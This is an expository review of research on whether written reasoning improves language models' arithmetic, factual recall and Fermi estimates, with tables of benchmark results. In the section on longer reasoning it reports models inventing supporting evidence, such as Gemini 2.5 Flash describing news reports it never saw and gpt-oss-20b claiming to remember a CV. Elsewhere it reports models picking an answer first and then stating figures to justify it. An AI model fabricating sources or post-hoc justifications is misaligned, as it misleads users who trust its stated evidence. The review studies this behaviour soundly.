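Asking for steps also adds little on GSM8K if a model already writes them out. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no special training in reasoning, from 67.3% to 81.4%. The scores of Mathstral-7B, which is tuned for mathematics, and Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 83.8% to 86.1% and from 88.6% to 90.9%, respectively.

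Worked examples lowered the scores of the two stronger models. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from GSM8K, and Qwen at most 87.6%. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating the style of the examples distracts these models from the problem.

The format of the answer can also distort such tests. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when the grading program looked for the final answer in GSM8K's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to restate its answer as a single number. Most of the apparent failures were in how the model stated the result.

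*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 85.7% on GSM8K with reasoning and 72.7% without it, but reasoning used about nine times as many tokens per problem (2,455 against 261).

The largest change is in how long a calculation a model can finish. In the word-and-number test by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, could do more than 100 steps in one answer with 80% accuracy. Claude-4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A small improvement at each step can have a large effect on the length. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting *t* steps right is *p* to the power *t*. The length at which its chance of success falls to *s* is then:

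number of steps = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends this to about 693 steps. These estimates are rough, because researchers have found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, and because models sometimes correct their mistakes.

Some of the advantage of reasoning models may come from using more tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, on competition problems. With equal token budgets, the versions without reasoning did about as well. But a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. A person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to trust, so one reliable attempt is more useful in practice.

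Models have also become better at calculating without written steps, though this ability has improved more slowly than calculating with them. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that GPT-5.5, without writing any reasoning, could answer about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. They attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

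The extra tokens do not always help. Ni ran Gemini 3 with its thinking level set to minimal and to high. It used 293 tokens per request at the minimal setting and 6,247 at the high setting, 21.3 times as many.

| Test | Minimal thinking | High thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic number tasks, shorter numbers | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Basic number tasks, longer numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Arithmetic problems | 77.0% | 77.2% |
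| Arithmetic problems set in a context | 77.2% | 77.0% |
| School-style word problems | 26.4% | 78.2% |
| Word problems with an added clause | 10.5% | 56.3% |

Ni concludes that reasoning makes up for weak procedures on long numbers but can introduce errors into easy tasks. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The comparison uses one model, and Ni gives no sample sizes or margins of error for it, so it is hard to tell whether the six-point loss on shorter numbers is more than chance. Visible replies at the minimal setting also averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 at the high setting, so they probably contained some working, which would mean the comparison doesn't cleanly test steps against no steps.

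The word-problem scores look especially doubtful. It would be strange for Gemini 3 to solve only 26.4% of them when Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, solved 67.3% of the original GSM8K problems they are based on. Claude Opus 4.6 also did better with the added clause (85.5%) than without it (75.7%), although the clause should make the problems harder. Format or grading issues could explain both results. The improvement on longer numbers is more believable because it agrees with the other studies of long calculations.

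Some independent evidence supports the finding that reasoning can reduce accuracy on easy tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested simple operations on letters and found that reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes but made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which extra reasoning generally helped with arithmetic and logic but did little for answers to simple factual questions, and sometimes made them worse.

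### How errors in the inputs combine

Errors in the inputs carry through to the result even when the calculation is perfect. Their size in the result depends on whether the calculation adds or multiplies, and on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

Take a meal of three items that really contain 30, 24 and 26 g of carbohydrate, for a total of 80 g. Suppose a model's value for each item is typically off by 20%, in the sense of a standard deviation. That is 6 g for the first item, 4.8 g for the second and 5.2 g for the third. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they partly cancel when the model adds the items. The squares of the typical errors add up, so the typical error of the total is the square root of their sum:

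√(6² + 4.8² + 5.2²) = √86.08 ≈ 9.3 g

The error in the meal total is 11.6%, well below the 20% error on each item. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the mean absolute error is about 7.4 g, and about 58% of estimates fall within the 7.5 g tolerance that NutriBench uses. The other 42% fall outside it even though the model makes no mistakes in addition.

Now suppose the model overestimates every item by 20%, perhaps because it assumes portions that are too large. Nothing cancels:

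6 + 4.8 + 5.2 = 16 g

The total is off by the full 20%, and the estimate misses the tolerance every time. Real errors probably fall somewhere between these two cases. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two items, the typical error of the total is:

√(86.08 + 169.92 × *r*)

The second number is twice the sum of 6 × 4.8, 6 × 5.2 and 4.8 × 5.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 13.1 g.

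Splitting a meal into more items reduces only the independent part of the error. For *n* items of equal size, independent errors of 20% per item shrink to 20%/√*n* of the total, while a shared bias of 20% stays at 20%. Shared bias is a real concern, because four models in the energy estimates of Riccio and colleagues consistently overestimated small portions and underestimated large ones. Forgetting an item would be worse than any of these errors, since the total would be 24 to 30 g too low. If written steps prevent that, they can make the total much more accurate even when the estimate for each item is no better.

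Multiplication is less forgiving. A rough estimate of how much rice a country eats in a year might multiply the number of people by the meals per person and the grams per meal. Suppose each factor is typically off by a factor of two, which is 0.301 on a scale of powers of ten. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so independent errors combine in the same way as before, but on the logarithmic scale:

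√(0.301² + 0.301² + 0.301²) ≈ 0.52

The result is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (10^0.52). If all three factors are twice their true values, the result is eight times too high. Each uncertain factor in a product increases the percentage error, whereas adding more independent items to a sum reduces it.

All of these figures are for a model that calculates without mistakes, so neither longer reasoning nor a Python interpreter would reduce them. GPT-4o's worst carbohydrate estimates came from wrong inputs, and only better input values would improve estimates like these.

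## Whether reasoning helps a model recall a stored figure

A closed-book model can get better input values only by recalling them, and it is not obvious why writing something first would help. Recalling the year an organization was founded, for example, takes no calculation or intermediate steps. Older studies also give little reason to expect a benefit. Sprague and colleagues found almost no gain from written steps on questions outside mathematics and symbolic or logical reasoning, and Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that having a model write a row of dots before its answer worked no better than having it answer at once. Studies of newer reasoning models are more favorable, but the benefit they find is limited.

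### Tests of closed-book recall

Many of these studies use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts that OpenAI released in late 2024. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates and questions with doubtful answers. (The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.)

The answers in both sets are a mix of names, places, dates and quantities. In the original, 32.8% are dates and 24.1% are people's names, while the shorter version is more evenly balanced. Its questions include how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017–18 (25) and the longitude of Lilongwe.

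Numbers are also harder to grade than names. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour. The reference answer is 200, and one model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. The language model used for grading marked cases like this inconsistently. Haas and colleagues therefore gave number questions a range of accepted answers, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the whole set from 56.5 to 58.4. The effect on the number questions must have been larger, since the change affected only those.

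A similar benchmark, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions on subjects that many people ask about, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. It too mixes people, dates and places. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report these closed-book scores:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% |
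| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% |

The scores date from December 2025 and do not reflect the current state of the art, because developers have released stronger models since. They are also weak evidence on whether reasoning helps. GPT-4.1, which has no special training in reasoning, beat GPT-5.1 and came within about four points of GPT-5. The models differ in size, training data and how readily they decline to answer. Any of these differences could explain the gaps, so a fair test has to compare the same model with and without reasoning.

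### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, made that comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which let the user switch reasoning off. They used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The answers in the second set are all authors, spouses, manufacturers or music labels, so none are numerical.

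Reasoning improved recall in all three models on both question sets. The gain was often larger when the researchers counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was right. That measure shows what a model can recall, but a person who asks once gets only one attempt. About a tenth of the SimpleQA Verified questions require some inference or several facts, and reasoning helped no more on these than on the simple ones. There are few such questions, but the result suggests that the gains did not come from breaking questions into parts.

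To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with the filler. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode does not fully explain the improvement.

With its real reasoning, the model scored 27.9%, but on only 975 of the 1,000 questions, so the comparison is approximate. Still, filler seems to account for most of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt. Extra tokens probably help by allowing more computation, as they do in arithmetic, even when they contain nothing meaningful. Models from 2022 got no benefit from dots, so models may learn to use filler through training in reasoning. Lengthening the filler increased the benefit up to about 2,048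 tokens, then reduced it.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on. The reasoning contained no relevant facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model couldn't run. Filler of the same length also produced 2018, but a single short phrase did not. This is one hand-picked case, and the model's answers vary between attempts, so it illustrates the effect but adds little evidence for it.

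The example also shows how poorly percentage tolerances suit dates. A 5% margin around 2018 would accept any year from 1918 to 2118.

The content of the reasoning also matters, especially over many attempts, where filler never matched real reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and asked the question again with only the remaining facts in the input. Even with reasoning off, the model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For example, it named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after seeing a list of the first nine, which it had in effect retrieved from its own memory while reasoning.

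The context a model recalls can also be false. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash again, this time with web search, to check every fact in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false.

Much of that gap could come from hard questions, which tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, and those with false facts still led to wrong answers more often. The difference was smaller, and some of it may be noise, since they included questions with as few as ten attempts of either kind. Even a real difference would not prove that false facts cause wrong answers, because an attempt that starts badly may produce both.

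Keeping only the attempts whose stated facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to an estimated 31.3%. The practical value is doubtful because checking the facts required a web search, and anyone with a search tool could look up the answer instead.

### Facts a model has stored but does not recall

A model may give the wrong year because it never stored the right one, or because it stored the year but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test to distinguish these causes and applied it to 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

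To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then ask it to finish the sentence or answer a question about what comes next. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's eight answers to either task are right. They keep reasoning off for this part so that the model can't work the answer out.

To test recall, they remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask for the fact in its original direction, such as the year a bridge opened, and two ask in reverse, such as which bridge opened in that year. The model has to get all four right more than half the time. This table gives some of the results, as percentages of all the facts:

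| Model | Stored | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |

Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Those models also gave the right answer in more of their eight attempts. This suggests that reasoning did more than make their answers more varied, which would have made them less consistent.

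The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look wide. A fact counts as stored after one success, but as recalled only after four. The text before the fact also averages about 116 words, which gives the model a lot of help. A person who wants a figure usually asks in the original direction, where the models do better. On those questions, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts without reasoning. Reasoning added about 12 points, which left about 5% unrecalled.

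The high storage figures may not apply to many of the numbers people ask for. The researchers used only facts that don't change over time, so the year a city was founded could qualify but its current population could not. Wikipedia is also probably in every model's training data. A model has probably seen a country's revised growth rate for one quarter, or the carbohydrate content of a regional dish, far less often.

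Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning helped more with the rare facts, adding 20.1 points compared with 11.3 for the popular ones.

Chain-of-thought prompting had weaker effects than trained reasoning. Asking for steps made most of the Gemma 3 models, which aren't specially trained to reason, more likely to give at least one right answer but less consistent. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the training caused the difference. It is still a reason for caution about the carbohydrate results, because GPT-4o was responding to a chain-of-thought prompt when it recalled wrong values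 for foods, and a reasoning model might have recalled better ones.

### Longer reasoning and more wrong answers

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested whether 14 reasoning models answer factual questions better when they reason for longer. They raised the effort setting or token budget where a model had one. For the other models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts.

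For most of the models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy almost didn't change. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro each gained more than six points on SimpleQA when their token budget rose from 256 to 1,024, but did not improve further at 2,048. At the lowest budgets, they often ran out of tokens before finishing.

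Wrong answers often increased with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the share rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions that the model had declined to answer at the lower setting. A few models gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned for longer, mostly because they declined more often. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer to a question, it declined to answer in 93% of cases rather than finding the right answer.

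In one of the two examples that involve figures, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. At low reasoning effort, its reasoning included several years around 2012, and it declined to answer. At high effort, its reasoning repeatedly returned to 2005 and included claims of remembering a list of fellows and a CV with that date. It answered 2005, but the correct year was 1993.

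In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the amount of a 2006 bail bond. It declined to answer with a budget of 256 tokens, but with 512 it described news reports that supposedly agreed on $2,000,000, though it had no access to any. The correct amount was $3,000, so the answer was too high by a factor of 667, or 2.8 orders of magnitude.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Gekhman and Calderon, but Zhao and colleagues mainly compare shorter reasoning with longer reasoning, while the other two studies compare reasoning with none. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also compare short reasoning with none. The first two columns below show their results on SimpleQA as shares of all questions, and the last column is derived from those two.

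| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

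(For the two GPT-5 models, "off" is the minimal setting, which used no reasoning tokens in this test.)

GPT-5 benefited most from reasoning. With an average of 477 reasoning tokens, it gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones. Using about ten times as many tokens barely changed its overall score. A little reasoning therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, at least for this model.

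The other models' results show why accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether reasoning helps. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave many more right answers, but its wrong answers rose by even more, and about 30% of the answers it gave were right with or without reasoning. The two Qwen models recalled no more figures with reasoning on, but they declined to answer far more often, which is an improvement for someone who would otherwise have trusted a wrong figure.

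These gains probably extend to years and quantities. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, so if reasoning had not helped with dates, GPT-5's overall gain of 21.3 points would have required a gain of nearly 32 points on the other questions. That is possible, but some improvement in both seems more likely.

A larger gap in the evidence is that all three studies grade answers only as right or wrong. Answering 2019 instead of 2018 counts the same as answering $2,000,000 instead of $3,000, so the results do not show whether reasoning reduces the average size of numerical errors. Reasoning could raise both the number of right answers and the average error, if the model's wrong answers are far enough off.

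### What a model's stored information allows

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the limited gains. They consider a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, that has *m* equally likely answers and that nobody could infer from other facts. Let *I* be the number of bits of information the trained model holds about the right answer. One bit is enough to halve the number of candidates.

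Everything the model writes while reasoning comes from the model itself. However long it reasons, the text can't contain more information about the answer than the model already held. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a minimum error rate, with declined questions counted as errors:

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*

Suppose the answer is one of 200 years. Log₂ 200 is about 7.64, so the formula gives the limits in the third column:

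| What the model has stored | *I* | Highest accuracy the formula allows | Highest accuracy actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 13% | 0.5% |
| The right decade | 4.3 bits | 70% | 10% |
| The right year | 7.6 bits | 100% | 100% |

The formula is loose. It allows a model that knows only the decade to be right 70% of the time, even though such a model can only guess among ten years. The underlying principle, that reasoning can't supply a fact the model has no information about, is stronger than the formula.

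The limit is the same whether a model answers at once or writes 10,000 tokens. It therefore doesn't rule out an improvement from reasoning when the model has stored the answer, and it is consistent with GPT-5's doubled score. It also can't explain why the gains level off after a few hundred tokens rather than a few thousand. Zhao and colleagues accept that reasoning can help a model use what it has stored, and apply the limit to facts that are missing or only weakly stored.

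How often that happens probably depends on the model and the questions. GPT-5 had stored 95% of the Wikipedia facts, and at that rate the limit would hardly affect it. It has probably stored a smaller share of the SimpleQA answers, because many of them appear on only a few websites. Reasoning did not improve the Qwen models' accuracy on SimpleQA, as one would expect if they had never stored most of the answers.

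The assumption that each fact is unrelated to any other also fails for many dates and quantities. A model may be unable to recall when someone won a prize, but still recall that the prize began in 1990 and that the winner died in 2003. If the prize is never awarded posthumously, only 14 years are possible. Working through such constraints adds no information to the model, but it can bring a wrong year much closer to the right one. The formula doesn't capture this benefit because it counts all wrong years as equally wrong.

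The researchers separately observed that longer reasoning makes a model answer more questions, which the formula does not predict either. But once a model has reached its limit on right answers, answering more questions can only add errors. An outside source can raise the limit because it provides information the model lacks.

### Comparing two quantities

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, only on numerical facts. They asked each model which of two things had the larger or smaller value, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten quantities, including building heights, city populations and stadium capacities. Separately, they asked each model for the values themselves.

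Ranking the pairs by the models' own figures was more accurate than asking the models to compare them directly. A model could give a greater length for the Nile than for the Danube and still choose the Danube as the longer river. Similarly, in the food energy estimates of Riccio and colleagues, four models could state the energy per 100 g but failed to apply it to a portion.

The models often relied on superficial cues instead of their own figures. The strongest cue was the order of the two names. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. The models also tended to choose the more famous item. A simple formula based on such cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than their own figures did. The largest models used their figures more, particularly when those figures were accurate.

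The researchers then switched on reasoning in three Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, and agreement between the models' choices and their separately stated figures rose by almost the same amount. If the models had simply recalled two values and compared them, agreement should have been close to 100%, but it stayed well below that.

When Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning, they found that the models often chose an item before stating any numbers and then gave figures that supported the choice. Sometimes these figures differed from the ones the same model gave when asked directly. A model's answer therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the figures in its reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained no figures, and some reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer. The researchers don't report how common each pattern was, and larger reasoning models may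 behave differently.

For models like these, asking for each value separately and comparing the two in code would probably be safer. The choice would then agree with the model's figures, but the figures could still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gives half the true length for every river would still rank the rivers correctly.

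## Estimating quantities that no source states

People also ask for figures that nobody has published, such as how many golf balls it would take to flood the Earth's land, or the average pay in a narrowly defined group of jobs. A model can't recall or look up such a figure, so it has to estimate it from related knowledge. In the studies so far, written steps and extra reasoning have improved these estimates only a little, although written steps ought to be useful for a task that involves both recall and calculation.

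### A Fermi problem worked through

Fermi problems, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to measure or calculate exactly. An answer usually counts as good if it has the right power of ten. The usual method is to break the quantity into factors that are easier to guess.

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models how many standard US marbles fill a one-cup measuring cup. The researchers filled a real cup and counted 62. A sensible chain has three factors:

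marbles = volume of the cup × share of the space that marbles fill / volume of one marble

A US cup holds 14.4 cubic inches, and a marble five-eighths of an inch across has a volume of 0.128 cubic inches. Dividing the two gives 113 marbles, but marbles leave gaps. If they fill about 60% of the cup, the estimate is 68, which is within 10% of the actual count.

Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, answered the question 30 times with written steps and gave 30 different numbers, from 0 to 73,384. The highest came from these values:

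| Factor | Reasonable value | Model's value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of the cup | 14.4 cubic inches | 3,843.88 cubic inches | 266 times too high |
| Volume of a marble | 0.128 cubic inches | 0.05236 cubic inches | 2.4 times too high |
| Share of space filled | About 0.6 | Left out, so in effect 1 | 1.7 times too high |

A cup of that size would hold more than 16 gallons. The answer is too high by 3.07 orders of magnitude, and the wrong cup volume accounts for 2.43 of them. The division is also slightly off (it should give about 73,413), but that hardly matters, so a calculator would not have helped. Looking up the volume of a cup would have removed most of the error.

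### Prompts that set out the steps

Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, tested whether more detailed prompts improve such estimates. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B 556 problems from realFP, a public set of Fermi problems. The level 0 prompt gave no instructions beyond the problem. At level 2 it added a goal and a list of sub-tasks, and at level 4 it also described what a good answer should contain. Each model wrote its own detailed prompts. The score for an estimate *e* of a true value *t* is:

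score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(*e*/*t*)| / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, an answer off by a factor of ten scores 0.67, and one off by a factor of a thousand or more scores 0.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 sort the problems. It labelled 252 as standard (clear, neutral and concise), such as estimating what fraction of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and the other 304 as specific, such as the golf-ball problem. Each cell below gives the scores at levels 0, 2 and 4.

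| Model | All problems, as published | Standard | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.398, 0.420, 0.418 | 0.442, 0.491, 0.500 | 0.367, 0.367, 0.353 |
| GPT-4 | 0.466, 0.479, 0.500 | 0.511, 0.527, 0.568 | 0.467, 0.481, 0.499 |
| Llama 3 | 0.439, 0.469, 0.460 | 0.546, 0.546, 0.556 | 0.439, 0.468, 0.459 |

Some of the published overall scores must be wrong. GPT-4's overall score at level 0 is lower than its score on either type of problem, which is impossible for an average of the two. The overall scores for GPT-4 and Llama 3 almost match their scores on specific problems, so they may have been copied from the wrong column. Weighting the scores on the two types by the number of problems in each gives GPT-4 an overall score of about 0.49 at level 0 and 0.53 at level 4.

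Even with this correction, the improvement is small. With errors capped at a factor of 1,000, GPT-4's typical error fell from a factor of about 35 to about 26. The type of problem generally made more difference than the prompt. The models could write out their working at level 0 too, so the study doesn't show how they perform without written steps.

A detailed prompt can also contain a bad plan. The level 2 prompt for the golf-ball problem includes a plan to divide the volume of the land by the volume of a ball. But the sea would have to rise over its own area as well as over the land, so this plan gives far too few balls even if every figure is correct.

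Leaving the arithmetic to code made estimates less accurate in a test by Fortuna and Bertalanič (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026). Five open models listed the factors for realFP problems, and code multiplied them. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Their explanation is that a product of several wrong factors can be further from the truth than a single wrong guess. Multiplying in code helped in the food energy study by Riccio and colleagues, but there the formula was fixed and the model had to recall only one value.

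Adding reference values to the calculator prompt increased the error further. This is a weak test of retrieval because every problem came with the same list of constants. Giving each model a different template for breaking the problem down reduced the error by 0.10 orders of magnitude, but the reduction was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of prompts they tried.

### Averaging repeated estimates

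Because Mixtral's answers vary widely, another possible remedy is to sample many chains of reasoning and take a central value. Chuang and colleagues sampled 30 chains per question and compared the median with the mean, the most common answer, and a single answer generated with no randomness. This table gives the average error, as a multiple of the true value, on 15 questions about filling containers with marbles, sweets or coins.

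| Model | Median | Most common | Mean | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.57 | 28.11 | 80.40 | 12.81 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median did best for all ten models on these questions, although it barely helped GPT-4. The estimates are still poor. Answering 0 every time would score 1.00, which is as good as GPT-4's median. The median guess of a group of American students was better, scoring 0.57.

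On 15 questions about events in 2024, such as Ford's sales in one quarter, the median for seven of nine models was off by 8% to 10%. But each question gave the previous figure, usually from a year earlier, and repeating that figure would have produced an average error of 8.5%, so the low errors are weak evidence of the models' ability to estimate.

Taking the median of several estimates limits the effect of outliers but doesn't correct an error that all the estimates share. Suppose five chains of reasoning estimate the number of marbles in a cup as 20, 45, 65, 110 and 5,000, and the true number is 62. The mean is 1,048 because of the one absurd answer, but the median is 65. If every chain also assumed the cup had twice its true volume, the estimates would double and the median would be 130. Sampling a thousand more chains with the same assumption would probably keep the median near 130.

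Chuang and colleagues found a shared bias of this kind when they asked models to predict Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each state in 2024. All the methods they tested favored Harris. The medians from Llama-2-7B came closest to the result, implying 194 electoral votes for Donald Trump, who won 312. The other methods implied 148 to 191.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much of the error is shared. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 realFP problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers were within about a factor of three of the truth on 12% to 34% of problems, depending on the model, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. The researchers split the error of each answer, in orders of magnitude, into three parts:

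error = the model's overall bias + its typical error on that problem + scatter between answers

Let *A* be the variance of the typical error across problems and *B* the variance of the scatter. Averaging *N* independent answers then gives:

mean squared error = bias² + *A* + *B*/*N*

Only the last term shrinks as *N* grows. In the median model, *A* made up 90.6% of *A* + *B*, so averaging had little scatter to remove. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%. If each model's answers to a problem had been equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

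The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference between this result and the large gains that Chuang and colleagues report. When errors are measured as percentages, a single answer of 73,384 marbles outweighs hundreds of reasonable ones, and taking the median removes its effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič measure errors in orders of magnitude and cap each at five. When they asked their own models the 15 container questions, the median gain was still only 2.1%, though one model gained 21.7%.

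Different models also tended to make similar mistakes. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers, but no combination was significantly better than the most accurate model alone. Letting five copies of a model see and revise each other's answers made them agree more often but hardly changed the typical error on a problem. After two rounds of revision, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the problems for 12 of the 15 models. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

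All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This pattern accounted for part of their shared error, but explained only about 17% of *A*. Four models similarly overestimated small food portions and underestimated large ones.

These results may not carry over to reasoning models, because the researchers kept reasoning modes off and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. In one of their two main prompts, they also asked for the answer before the reasoning, an order that brought no benefit in Wei and colleagues' 2022 tests. But a second run with only the other prompt produced almost the same pattern.

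### Statistics made to order

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested models on practical quantities that are unlikely to appear in their training data. They used three datasets: job postings on Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and NHANES, a US health survey. They chose up to three conditions at random, kept the records that met them, and calculated an average, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls within a given range.

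The researchers kept a statistic only if each added condition shifted the average by at least 5%. The final set has 178 statistics: 43 on jobs, 61 on finance and 74 on health. Nineteen of these have no conditions, so some of them may be published figures.

Models answer with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve with a mean of 85 kg and a standard deviation of 3 kg. The standard deviation should express the model's doubt about the average, which is much smaller than the variation between people. Renda and colleagues took the mean of the distribution as the estimate and compared its error with that of an estimate from a few real records in the same group:

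error ratio = the model's mean absolute error / the expected mean absolute error from five records

A ratio below 1 means that the model's estimate is more accurate than one based on a sample of, for example, five patients. Most of the models were about as accurate as a sample of five, or less accurate. They differed little from each other, except that Llama 3.1 70B did worse. The three reasoning models among the six (o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B) were not clearly more accurate than GPT-4o. The researchers left Llama 3.1 8B out of the main comparison because it misread the units.

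The figure of five records averages very different results. This table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from real records.

| Statistics | Against 5 records | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37.0% | 21.7% | 8.7% |
| Finance | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Health | 74.3% | 59.5% | 37.8% |

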